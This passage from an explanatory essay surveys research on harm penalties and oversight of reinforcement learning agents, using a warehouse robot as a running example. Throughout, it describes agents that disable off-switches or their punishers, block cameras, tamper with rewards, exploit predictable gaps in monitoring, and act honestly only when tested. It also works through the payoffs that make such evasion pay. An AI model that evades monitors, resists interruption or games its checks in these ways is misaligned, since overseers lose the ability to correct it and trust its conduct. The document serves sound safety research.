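h = expected value of max(0, U under the default − U as things turned out)

Taking the maximum with zero means cases where the agent left the person better off don't offset cases where it left her worse off.

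In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Survival is the same, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. Treatment 2 therefore has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while treatment 1 has none. An agent that maximises U − λh, where λ is the extra weight on harm, prefers treatment 1 for any λ above zero.

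The definition covers some harms that a penalty for collisions misses. Locking a supervisor in the cold store, or getting them dismissed with a false report, leaves them worse off than if the robot had done nothing, so both acts count as harm.

However, it doesn't forbid force against the forklift driver. Richens and colleagues analyse a single affected person, but we can add up the results for all three workers. Knocking the driver down causes one injury and prevents two. An injury the robot causes counts 1 + λ times as much as one it prevents, so the robot stays put only if λ is above 1. If ten colleagues were in danger, λ would have to exceed 9. A developer can avoid this by leaving the workers' welfare out of the objective and subtracting only counterfactual harm from the robot's task reward, but the robot would then have no reason to help anyone.

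*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a camp of refugees whom a rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died either way, so the simple comparison gives zero harm, but most people would say that the drone harmed them. In the warehouse, if a falling crate is about to break the supervisor's arm, the robot could retaliate by breaking the arm a moment earlier and receive no penalty.

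Richens and colleagues have a more elaborate, path-dependent version of their measure and argue that a formal causal analysis resolves complicated cases. Beckers and colleagues instead ask whether the act caused the person to end up below a default level of well-being. People can disagree about that level, for example when a family and a hospital dispute whether a missed tumour harmed the patient, and Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition makes such disagreements explicit. Richens and colleagues object that this definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless acts and is too hard to compute except in simple models.

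Both definitions depend on a causal model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines versions of both relative to the agent's own internal model. If the robot itself computes the penalty and wrongly believes that the cold store is heated, it will assign only a small penalty to locking someone in.

Richens and colleagues prove that penalising the bad outcomes seen in training can't replace such a model in every environment. For any objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the best policy under that objective do needless harm, even if the agent retrains in the new conditions. The proof assumes that the person's welfare depends on outcomes to some degree. It gives developers a reason to retest an agent after its workplace changes, but it doesn't show how likely a harmful change is, so it can't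 be used to predict failure in any particular workplace.

### Avoiding harm or avoiding being seen

A reward function can penalise only detected harm. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that such penalties teach an agent to avoid getting caught. No detector is perfect, so training will sometimes reward a harmful act that nobody noticed. The rule "do no harm" then fits the rewards fairly well, but "do no harm unless nobody will find out" fits them better. Byrnes expects a capable learner to pick up the exception, much as an agent playing Pac-Man can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

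He thinks setting traps for the agent wouldn't change this, because an agent caught in a trap mostly learns to recognise traps. He compares the agent to a prisoner whom the guards have punished for several failed escapes. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will still leave.

The best reply, from a reader of the essay, was that overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent in training can't systematically exploit them. Two camera arrangements in the warehouse illustrate the difference between imperfect and exploitable oversight. In one, cameras cover nine of the ten aisles. In the other, they cover all ten, but each recording has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the robot can't tell when. If attacks are spread evenly across the aisles, both arrangements catch 90 percent of them.

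With a penalty of 100 points and random detection failures, the robot expects to lose 90 points for an attack in any aisle, which is more than the 47.5 points it would gain. If one aisle has no camera, the robot expects no penalty there, so raising the penalty can't deter an attack in that aisle. An auditor therefore learns little from an average detection rate unless the misses are unpredictable. The gridworld task is an extreme case of predictable misses because the supervisor was visibly absent half the time.

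Byrnes grants that AI assistants acting as monitors might keep an agent from going very far wrong. But he argues that they will still miss something, so the agent will want to break the rules if it ever becomes certain that it can get away with it. The point about monitors doesn't refute this narrower claim, but Byrnes doesn't establish it either. He offers an argument and no experiment, and he concedes that training often fails to find the highest-scoring strategy. He is mainly concerned with future systems that learn much as a brain does, and he extends the argument to language models only if reinforcement learning becomes the main source of their abilities.

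A developer can test for the problem by hiding a camera in the aisle that appears to have none and comparing how often the robot harms people there and elsewhere. If it harms people more often in that aisle, training has taught it to avoid being seen. If there is no difference, the robot may have learned to avoid harm, or it may have noticed the camera.

### Penalty, constraint, priority or block

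Instead of subtracting points for harm, a developer can limit the average harm the agent may do, rank avoiding harm above every other aim, or block the agent's harmful actions. The table applies each method to an attack on the supervisor, assuming in the first two columns that the attack is certain to be detected.

| | Attack worth 47.5 points | Attack worth 500 points | Attack that nothing detects |
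|---|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty of 100 | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays |
| Limit of one injury per 1,000 shifts | Can pay within the limit | Can pay within the limit | Pays |
| Absolute priority for avoiding harm | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Block on harmful actions | Would pay, but the robot can't do it | Would pay, but the robot can't do it | Pays, and the robot can do it |

Giving absolute priority to avoiding harm is the only approach that removes an agent's reason to retaliate no matter how much it stands to gain, and it works only for harm that is detected. Under a finite penalty or a limit on average harm, retaliation can still be worthwhile if the gain is large enough. Blocking harmful actions prevents the agent from retaliating but doesn't remove its reason to do so.

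**A limit on average harm.** The usual way to enforce such a limit is with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on harm that the training procedure adjusts as it goes. After each step the multiplier changes by

η × (measured harm rate − permitted harm rate)

and never drops below zero. With the settings that Han used, η = 0.5 and a permitted rate of 10 percent, a measured rate of 30 percent raises the multiplier by 0.1 per step. *SafeDojo* (2026), which uses this method to train models that control robots from images and instructions, gives the main argument for it. With a fixed penalty, the balance between safety and performance depends heavily on a weight that someone has to pick by hand.

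The multiplier still lets the agent trade injuries for reward, however. An agent that is allowed one injury per 1,000 shifts, and that maximises reward within that limit, will cause the injury that gains it the most. It would choose an attack on the supervisor worth 47.5 points over careless driving that saves 3. A limit of zero would rule out both, but if some accidents are unavoidable, the multiplier will keep rising until it reaches the developer's cap.

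The limit also applies to measured harm, and Han shows that if the measurement is too high by b, the true rate settles at the permitted rate minus b. With a limit of 10 percent, a detector that reads 5 points too low would let the true rate settle at 15 percent. In Han's experiments, an automatic scorer overstated how often the model refused legitimate requests by 16 percentage points. Meeting a 10 percent limit would have required a true rate of −6 percent, so the multiplier kept rising even though the model refused only about 2 percent of legitimate requests. After Han corrected the scores and stopped GRPO from cancelling the multiplier, harmful answers fell from 8.9 to 4.8 percent.

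Researchers have started applying such limits to language models and agents built on them. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats writing as a series of actions and requires the expected value of a measure of harmful behaviour to stay below a threshold. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) trained a clinical agent with ordinary GRPO and with a constrained version. The constrained agent did better on both safety measures but still missed 82.1 percent of the referrals it should have made, and the method gives no formal guarantee of safety. By contrast, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents that use software tools on a single reward that combines safe tool use and refusals with other criteria. That is closer to a finite penalty, so a large enough gain on the task could outweigh the safety terms.

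Avoiding harm can be given absolute priority over reward. The robot then compares two actions by expected harm first, and considers reward only if they tie, so no gain from intimidating the supervisor can justify injuring her. Philosophers and economists call such a ranking lexical, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

But real actions almost never carry exactly the same risk of harm. If one route has a 1.00 in a million chance of injuring someone and another has a 1.01 in a million chance, the robot takes the first even if it earns no reward there, and its choice may depend on errors in the estimates. Treating all risks below one in 10,000 as equal would let the robot do its work, but there would be no penalty for harm below that threshold. And if the ranking counts all injuries, whoever causes them, the robot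 has to knock the forklift driver down however much reward it loses, because one injury is fewer than two.

A shield like the one Alshiekh and colleagues built blocks unsafe actions. It uses a safety rule and a rough model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to a violation, then either offers the agent only safe actions or replaces an unsafe one before it takes effect. In one example, the agent controls the flow into a 100-litre water tank. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres a second can flow in, so the shield prevents the agent from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

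If the rule and the model are right, the shield works whatever the agent has learned. But the agent may learn little about avoiding harm, because the shield keeps it from experiencing the bad outcome. Könighofer and colleagues tested this by training neural-network agents to play Snake, then having each play 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it.

| Training | Games won without the shield | Games won with the shield |
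|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with −100 for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with −100 for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

The agent trained without a shield won the most games once the shield was removed. Subtracting points for blocked actions only partly helped the agents trained with one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the shield penalises actions that might lead to a crash later, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what causes a crash. Like Alshiekh and colleagues, they conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

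When nobody can write a rule for which actions to block, a developer can train a neural network to block them using examples. Saunders and colleagues had a person block catastrophic actions for about four hours, then trained a network to take over. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, an early version worked until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the network failed to detect the danger, so it could score points by dying again. The penalty for attempting a blocked action didn't prevent this, because the agent received it only when the network detected the attempt.

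Correcting mislabelled examples and retraining the network cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but did not eliminate deaths. Supervision can also take a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate that if catastrophes in Pong had been as rare from the start as they became later in training, collecting enough examples would have taken 110 days of human time. Any block that works also reduces the agent's reward each time it stops an act that would have earned more, so the agent could earn more by getting rid of the block.

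## Checking whether the agent gains by disabling its punisher

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone at a conference in London. The drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike and sometimes refused. In Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. After the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

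None of this happened, even in simulation. Hamilton later told the conference's organisers that he had misspoken, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* (2023). He said that he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested a weaponised AI in this way. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the simulation took place. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), a PolitiFact fact-check, rated the claim false.

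Hamilton still thought the outcome was plausible. Experts interviewed for DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* were sceptical. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, didn't think it could have happened as described. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, said that reinforcement learning agents mostly surprise people by taking directions literally or exploiting flaws in the reward, and rarely by understanding their situation and turning on a controller.

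### Which acts cost the drone points

A flaw in the reward is enough to make the drone in the story attack its operator, even without that kind of understanding. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each, the operator refuses four of the strikes, and the penalty for killing the operator is 50 points. The drone's gain from killing the operator depends on what it is allowed to do when it hears nothing from them.

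| | Silence counts as permission | Silence counts as refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the operator | 60 | 60 |
| Kill the operator | 50 | −50 |
| Destroy the tower | 100 | 0 |

If silence counts as permission, the penalty makes killing the operator worse than obeying, but it doesn't apply to destroying the tower, which isn't a person. If the trainers penalised that too, the drone could still gain the same 40 points by cutting the link in any other way.

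If silence counts as refusal, the drone has no reason to attack either target. Hamilton's drone supposedly needed a human decision before each strike, so it is unclear why killing the operator would have helped it. The War Zone asked whether the drone could rewrite its own parameters, and why the designers would deduct points for attacks on friendly forces rather than make them impossible. Even if each strike required an explicit yes, the drone would still gain 10 points for each refusal it could turn into a yes, for example by misreporting what it had found.

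The drone's attack on the tower is obstruction, not revenge, even though it comes right after a penalty. Without the penalty, destroying the tower would have scored the same 100 points as killing the operator, so the penalty only removed one of two equally good options. The drone would also gain by destroying the tower before the operator had ever refused a strike or anyone had deducted a point.

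### Who delivers the penalty

Hamilton's trainers deducted points even though the operator was dead, so the penalty can't have depended on him. The warehouse supervisor's penalties might depend on her. Take the robot's trips down the shared aisle again, one per step, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, and suppose the supervisor types in a penalty of H points for each injury. If the robot spends 2 points' worth of time locking her in an office, and nobody replaces her, it avoids an average loss of 0.001H on every later step. At γ = 0.99 the later steps count as 99, so locking her up gains the robot

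0.099H − 2

The agent gains by disabling its punisher once the penalty H exceeds about 20. The gain is about 8 points for a penalty of 100 and 97 for a penalty of 1,000. A developer who raises the penalty to discourage harm therefore also increases the agent's gain from disabling the person who enters it. If the robot locks her up where she can't reach the keyboard, she can't penalise it for that either.

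If a fixed function calculates the penalty from camera images, locking up the supervisor doesn't help the robot avoid it. The robot loses the 2 points, and another H if the function counts confinement as harm. When auditing a harm penalty, it therefore helps to check whether the penalty would still apply if each person involved in delivering it were absent.

The supervisor may also enter the robot's rewards. If she gives it 5 points for each trip, then at γ = 0.99 the robot loses 495 points by locking her up, far more than it avoids in penalties. This gives it a reason to keep her at the keyboard, but also to influence what she types. A fixed function has similar weaknesses, because it runs on a computer and takes its inputs from sensors, and a capable enough robot might be able to alter either.

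### Designing agents that don't gain by tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines these weaknesses with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the reward it observes. The diagram must then contain a chain of arrows from the agent's action, through the event, to its reward. A missing chain therefore rules out a reason to tamper, but the diagrams can't prove that one exists, because the chain can be present even when the agent lacks the goal.

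The main example is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Stepping on a tile that represents the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on two other tiles changes what rocks and diamonds are worth. An ordinary reward-maximising agent makes both valuable and collects both.

One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function. Suppose the warehouse robot could change its penalty for injuries from 100 points to zero. When evaluating that plan, it would still subtract 100 points for each injury after the change, so it wouldn't gain by making the change.

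Everitt and colleagues show that the result depends on how the agent treats its own future decisions. An agent that takes into account that changing its reward function would change its later behavior has a reason to protect the present function, even from its user. In the grid, this agent stays away from the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always follow its present function has no reason to protect or change it, so it doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. This second agent is easier to correct but less protected against accidental changes to its reward function.

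Both results require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if the supervisor can read the robot's settings and stops it whenever she dislikes them, because the settings then affect the robot without going through its actions. Rewards must also depend on the state of the world and not on later versions of the reward function. The result for the agent that protects its reward function also requires that the function carry no information about what will happen next.

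Another remedy is for the agent to treat the user's feedback as evidence of what she wants. Under similar assumptions, the agent's only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues note that the same incentive could lead an agent to interrogate its user by force. They also consider agents that fake the input to the reward function, for example by making diamonds appear where there are none. Basing the reward on the agent's estimate of the state of the world removes the incentive to fake the input, but only if the reward function can interpret that estimate correctly.

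These remedies wouldn't help with Hamilton's drone. Destroying the tower doesn't change the drone's reward function or sensors, and the drone really does destroy the extra missile sites. The function rewards something the operator forbade, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good one. An auditor should therefore consider the supervisor's power to stop the robot separately from her control over its score.

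### What the agent takes the reward to mean

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent may conclude that its goal is the reward signal itself. Suppose the supervisor presses a key that gives the robot 5 points whenever the shelves are tidy. The robot could conclude that it earns points for tidy shelves or for presses of the key, and everything it has seen fits both explanations. If the supervisor ever presses the key by mistake, the robot still gets the points, and no observation can refute the second explanation. A robot that acts on that explanation has a reason to take control of the key.

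The same ambiguity affects harm penalties, which might follow either injuries or entries in the supervisor's log. An agent that acts as if penalties follow log entries gains by preventing the entries, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

The argument only works if the agent learns its goal from rewards, considers both explanations, and plans far enough ahead to gain from taking control. The agent must also be able to take control and keep it, and must not be strongly biased towards the explanation its designers had in mind. *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary by Towards AI, includes the assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win. With that assumption, Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, according to the University of Oxford's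 *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*.

A critic can reject several of these premises. A robot that can only move boxes in a sealed simulation has no way to reach the key. An agent that looks only one step ahead won't spend time now to control later rewards. The most fundamental objection is that training may not produce an agent that cares about reward at all, as *Reward is not the optimization target* argues. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* also discusses this. If that objection is right, the argument still describes a possible kind of agent, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

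Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including short planning horizons, imitating people, avoiding risk, and inferring people's goals from their behaviour, but they have concerns about each. Judging plans by the present reward function is also harder here. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can query this function about any situation, including one in which it has locked up the supervisor. When a person enters the rewards by hand, the robot has no such function and has to predict what she would enter. A developer could train a model on her past scores for the robot to query, but the model might be wrong about situations she never scored.

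### Three toy experiments

In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed a small model of an agent that gets around its overseer. *AI Risk Demos*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, describes it as a grid of five by seven squares with six movable blocks and a hole. The designers want one block in the hole. A camera watches the bottom row and ends the run once one block has gone in, but the agent has a better chance of reward if it pushes in several, which it can do by first placing a block in front of the camera. Someone later built the model with a deep Q-network, a learning algorithm, and the agent learned to block the camera after perhaps 100,000 trials.

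In an animated version, *Toy model of the AI control problem* (2017), the agent's value estimates spread gradually through a table. At depth 6, the robot pushed one box into the hole and the camera then switched the robot off. It first blocked the camera at depth 17, pushing in two boxes, and by depth 20 it blocked the camera and pushed in all of them. It behaved well at first only because it hadn't yet found the more rewarding plan. *AI Risk Demos* points out that an agent with a good model of its environment could find such a plan without ever trying it, so its overseers would have no failed attempts to notice.

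Whether the agent gains by disabling its punisher depends on the exact rules. A reader of *Toy model of the AI control problem* recalled trying to make the demonstration behave deceptively and finding that, under the stated rules, the best move was to do what the humans wanted. A reader of Armstrong's original post, *A toy model of the control problem*, suggested ending the run whenever something obstructs the camera's view, in which case the agent would gain nothing by blocking the camera.

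The off-switch grid by Leike and colleagues, a small warehouse with a button that disables interruptions, gives the agent a much stronger incentive. As in their absent supervisor task, the agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one per step, so an interrupted agent finishes the 100-step run with −100. Since interruptions occur half the time, pressing the button raises the average score by more than 50 points, even though it makes the walk slightly longer.

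Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each. They ran each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training was unstable. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an extension of the deep Q-network, did not. These results show what each algorithm tends to learn when training goes reasonably well.

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) made the human more active. The agent earned 10 points for each step it spent in a work cell and lost one for each step elsewhere. A simulated human walked around the grid and pressed a red button when passing it. Each press moved the agent away from its work. The agent could disable the button by walking to it. Each agent trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps.

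| When the human pressed the button | Agent's total reward | Did it disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | Yes |
| During training, with a virtual world | 9,967 | No |
| Same, but with an immediate return to the real grid | 9,758 | No |

When interruptions began only after training, the agent had not learned to prevent them, and 50 button presses a trial lowered its score by 4,312 points, or about 86 points per press. When interruptions happened during training, it learned to walk to the button first and disable it, which left its score 22 points lower than if it had never been interrupted. If the loss per press stays the same when presses are rarer, disabling the button raises the agent's score whenever the human would otherwise press it more than about once every four trials.

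Riedl and Harrison proposed the virtual world as their solution. During an interruption, the agent's sensors and controls connect to a simulation in which it keeps working and earning points, while the human steers its body. Afterwards, a copy of the agent that can't learn steers the body back to work before the original regains control. The agent therefore never loses reward by being interrupted. Its 9,967 points include points earned in the simulation, since its body spent 263 steps away from work.

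Without the gradual return, the agent left the button alone in the original layout, but it disabled the button every time when Riedl and Harrison moved it and stopped deducting points outside the work cell. The gradual return prevented this, but they haven't proved that it always works, and it offers no guarantee if the agent can inspect or change the code that switches it to the simulation. The simulation also has to match the real world closely, which is easy for a grid but much harder for a warehouse.

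### Why some learning algorithms ignore interruptions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) explains why A2C and Rainbow might respond differently to the same off switch. It studies agents that may not carry out the action they chose, because a supervisor overrides it or their motors fail.

Suppose the robot is about to enter a corridor and earns 10 points for delivering a box at the far end, with no discounting between steps. Half the time, the supervisor makes the robot stand still inside the corridor, and it earns nothing. If the robot disables her switch before entering, it loses 2 points but can then deliver the box, for a total of 8.

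Q-learning, the method behind Rainbow, estimates the value of an action as

reward + γ × value of the best next action

Inside the corridor, the best next action is to keep going, which is worth 10 points. The algorithm uses that value even when the supervisor has made the robot stand still, so it assigns 10 points to entering the corridor and 8 to disabling the switch. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, and the supervisor can still interrupt it.

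A method called Sarsa estimates the value of the same action as

reward + γ × value of the next action taken

Half the time the robot's next action is to stand still, which has a value of 0. Sarsa therefore estimates the value of entering the corridor as 5, so the robot disables the switch.

Leike and colleagues had expected the difference to depend on whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is currently following. Sarsa and A2C are on-policy and Q-learning isn't. Langlois and Everitt reproduced the behaviour of Q-learning and ordinary Sarsa, but showed that this explanation doesn't hold in general by testing virtual Sarsa, which is also on-policy but ignores interruptions. The difference comes from which next action the algorithm learns from, and virtual Sarsa uses the one the policy would have chosen without the override.

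They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward. This method takes every effect of an interruption into account, whatever the cause. Besides the off switch, they used a grid where a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves mostly random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
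|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The two algorithms that left the switch alone also failed to avoid the whisky because, by default, they ignored all changes to their actions, including those caused by damage to themselves. A developer can separate drunken moves from the supervisor's overrides by recording the moves as effects of the environment and the overrides as changes to the action.

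How the software records an override therefore matters as much as the algorithm. Suppose the supervisor makes the robot stand still. Q-learning ignores the interruption if the log records the action as "stood still". But if the log records "moved forward" with the robot in the same place, the agent learns that moving forward often fails, and disabling the switch becomes worthwhile. Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation of Rainbow so that it learned from the action actually taken. Recording may also explain why Riedl and Harrison's agent disabled its button even though it used Q-learning. If the software presented the forced moves to the algorithm as changes in the environment, the algorithm would have counted the lost reward.

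In another experiment, Langlois and Everitt gave agents a choice between a simulated task and a real one. The agent could do either task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. Before allowing the real task, a supervisor tested the agent's policy in the simulation. If the agent exploited the flaw there, the supervisor stopped it and deducted 3 points. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, and the supervisor kept catching them. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulated task, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in the simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task, and so earned the most. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs.

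Langlois and Everitt consider the two low-scoring algorithms arguably preferable because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. An auditor who looked only at the simulation would have approved the evolution strategy and rejected the others.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover small problems in which the algorithm stores a separate value for each combination of state and action and keeps trying all of them. Interruptions can prevent this, since a supervisor who always stops the robot at the same place keeps it from learning what lies beyond. The results also don't carry over directly to language models. GRPO adjusts the policy using the rewards it receives, as A2C does, so there is no general reason to expect its policy to be unaffected by interruptions. Some language models have taken harmful actions in test scenarios to protect a goal, but they may have learned to do so from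 text rather than from being interrupted.

For the warehouse robot, a developer can train one copy with interruptions and another without, then give both access to the supervisor's switch in simulation. If only the first copy disables the switch, it probably learned to do so from the interruptions in training. If both do, the developer should look for another link between the switch and the reward, such as a shorter route that crosses the switch.

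## Simulating how a taste for retaliation evolves

An agent that retaliates only when it expects to gain can be easy to exploit. Suppose that in each round a thief can take 2 points from a victim, who can then spend 1 point to take 3 points from the thief. Punishing the thief doesn't bring back the 2 points, so it benefits the victim only if the thief steals less afterwards. If both players know that there are ten rounds, punishing in the last one prevents nothing, so the victim won't do it. A thief who expects this will steal in the last round whatever happened before, so punishing in the ninth round can't deter that theft. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The thief ends up with 20 points and the victim with −20, although the victim could have made every theft unprofitable by punishing it.

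This is the commitment problem: a threat doesn't deter if the other side expects it not to be worth carrying out. A taste for retaliation can solve it. If hurting a thief is worth 1.5 points to the victim, punishing always seems to earn the victim a net half point, even in the last round. The thief would then lose 1 point on every theft, so a thief that anticipates punishment leaves the victim alone. The victim ends up with 0 points instead of −20, without having to punish. If the thief keeps stealing anyway, the victim ends up with −30, so the taste is useful only against thieves that respond to it.

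### Rigid and flexible players

*Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) studies a game between a thief and a victim. In each of N rounds, the thief chooses whether to steal s points. The victim then chooses whether to give up c points to make the thief lose p points, where p is greater than s. Either player can be rigid, always acting the same way, or flexible, learning from the results.

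The table shows the points each pair would earn over ten rounds with s = 2, c = 1 and p = 3, excluding what the players lose while they learn.

| | Victim always punishes | Victim learns |
|---|---|---|
| Thief always steals | Thief −10, victim −30 | Thief 20, victim −20 |
| Thief learns | Thief 0, victim 0 | Depends on who gives in first |

A learner does best by giving in to a rigid opponent, so two opposite outcomes are stable. Either thieves always steal and victims learn to put up with it, or victims always punish and thieves learn to stop.

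Morris and colleagues find that which of these outcomes evolves depends on which of two learning players backs down first. As the table shows, if the victim backs down first, the thief earns 20 points and the victim −20. The thief already gets 20, so it gains nothing by becoming rigid, but the victim gains 20 by becoming a rigid punisher. If the thief backs down first, both earn nothing, and the thief gains 20 by becoming rigid. Selection therefore favours rigidity in whichever player would otherwise back down first.

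### Why a learning victim gives in

In an earlier study of theft and punishment, MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014), in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, simulated agents that use Q-learning. After each action, a Q-learner moves its estimate of that action's value towards the target described earlier, the reward plus γ times the value of the best next action:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

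The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. A small example shows how the victim can lose the contest. In it, α is 0.5, every estimate starts at 0, and both players count only immediate rewards (γ = 0).

In the first round, the thief steals and the victim punishes. The thief gains 2 points and loses 3, so its estimate for stealing falls to −0.5. The victim loses 1 point by punishing, so its estimate for punishing also falls to −0.5. Doing nothing now has the higher estimate for both, but learners occasionally try an action that looks worse to check whether it still is. When the thief steals again, the victim does not punish, and the thief's estimate rises to 0.75. After another unpunished theft, it is about 1.4. If the victim then punishes the next theft, the thief's estimate falls only to about 0.2, so it keeps stealing, while the victim's estimate for punishing falls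 to −0.75.

When the victim has given up, the thief benefits immediately from experimenting. The victim always loses a point immediately when it experiments, and any benefit comes later, through changes in the thief's behaviour.

A higher γ helps less than one might expect because the rule uses only the next situation, so punishing gets credit only to the extent that it changes the thief's next move. If the thief needs five punishments before it stops, the victim learns from each of the first four as if it had lost a point for nothing. A victim that understood how thieves learn could plan for this, but an independent learner can't, because it treats other agents as part of the environment.

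Morris and colleagues point out that flexibility lets a player adapt to different opponents, but in a competitive game it can also lead to systematically poor choices. How fast each side learns matters too. *Outlearning extortioners*, a study of players who refuse unfair demands in repeated games, models this with a single number that sets how fast the refusing player changes relative to its opponent. As the number approaches zero, the refusing player becomes completely inflexible.

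### A taste too strong to unlearn

A victim can keep learning and still punish every thief if its reward function makes punishing rewarding. This requires separating the points that decide which agents reproduce from the reward that guides their learning. Singh, Lewis and colleagues use the same separation in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* to study which reward functions lead to evolutionary success across different environments.

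In the simulation by MacGlashan and colleagues, agents reproduced in proportion to the objective rewards they collected. Each agent learned from its own subjective reward function, which evolved by natural selection. The agents typically evolved a bias to punish thieves that was too strong to unlearn. They also typically evolved a bias against stealing, but it was weak enough that they could quickly learn when stealing benefited them. They could therefore still exploit victims who didn't punish.

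Suppose an agent inherits a bonus of 1.5 points for punishing a thief. It loses 1 objective point each time it punishes, but its learning rule receives a reward of +0.5, so every punishment reinforces the habit. With a bonus of 0.5, the learning rule would receive −0.5, and the agent would eventually stop. A taste for punishment can survive learning on immediate rewards only if the bonus is larger than the objective points lost by punishing.

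Now suppose the agent also inherits an aversion that makes each theft feel half a point worse. Stealing from a victim who never punishes still earns a subjective 1.5 points, so the agent learns to do it. The aversion only lowers the chance of punishment needed to deter theft, from two thirds to one half.

An agent with the larger bonus is vengeful. Its taste for retaliation spread because it deterred thieves, but the agent doesn't have to calculate the deterrent effect. It would keep punishing a thief that can't learn, or one it will never meet again.

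MacGlashan and colleagues published their study as a one-page abstract without payoffs, learning rates or effect sizes. It shows that a taste for retaliation can evolve in one set of simulations, but readers cannot judge how sensitive the result is to the settings. The later analysis by Morris and colleagues is the better reason to take the result seriously, because they identify a condition under which rigid punishment should evolve and an opposite condition under which rigid theft should evolve.

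### Theft and punishment among people

MacGlashan and colleagues also ran an experiment with people and found a qualitatively similar pattern. Participants were flexible about stealing but persistent in punishing.

A larger experiment suggests how strong the human taste for retaliation is. *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, by Bone and Raihani, recruited 4,912 people online and paired them for a single anonymous game. One player could steal $0.20 from the other, who could then pay $0.05 up to four times to reduce the thief's earnings. Punishing couldn't deter anyone, because the players never met again. Each payment removed $0.15 for some victims but only $0.05 for others, which left the gap between the two players unchanged. The table gives the share of people who punished.

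| | Nothing stolen | Theft that didn't leave the victim poorer than the thief | Theft that left the victim poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment removes $0.15 | 4% | 19% | 34% |
| Payment removes $0.05 | 3% | 6% | 10% |

People punished thieves more than they punished partners who took nothing, even when punishing could not restore equality. Bone and Raihani interpret this as partly a desire for revenge. But about two thirds of the victims who had ended up poorer didn't punish at all, even at the better rate, and far fewer punished at the worse one. When people could restore equality, they most often chose the amount of punishment that did so. This taste for retaliation is weaker than the one the simulated agents evolved and depends more on the rate, although a single game can't show whether victims would keep punishing.

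*Outlearning extortioners* cites earlier experiments in which some human players who had consistently refused to be extorted also eventually stopped punishing the extortioner. This can happen when they know that the extortioner is a preprogrammed computer agent, whose behavior punishment cannot change.

### Preferences that others can see

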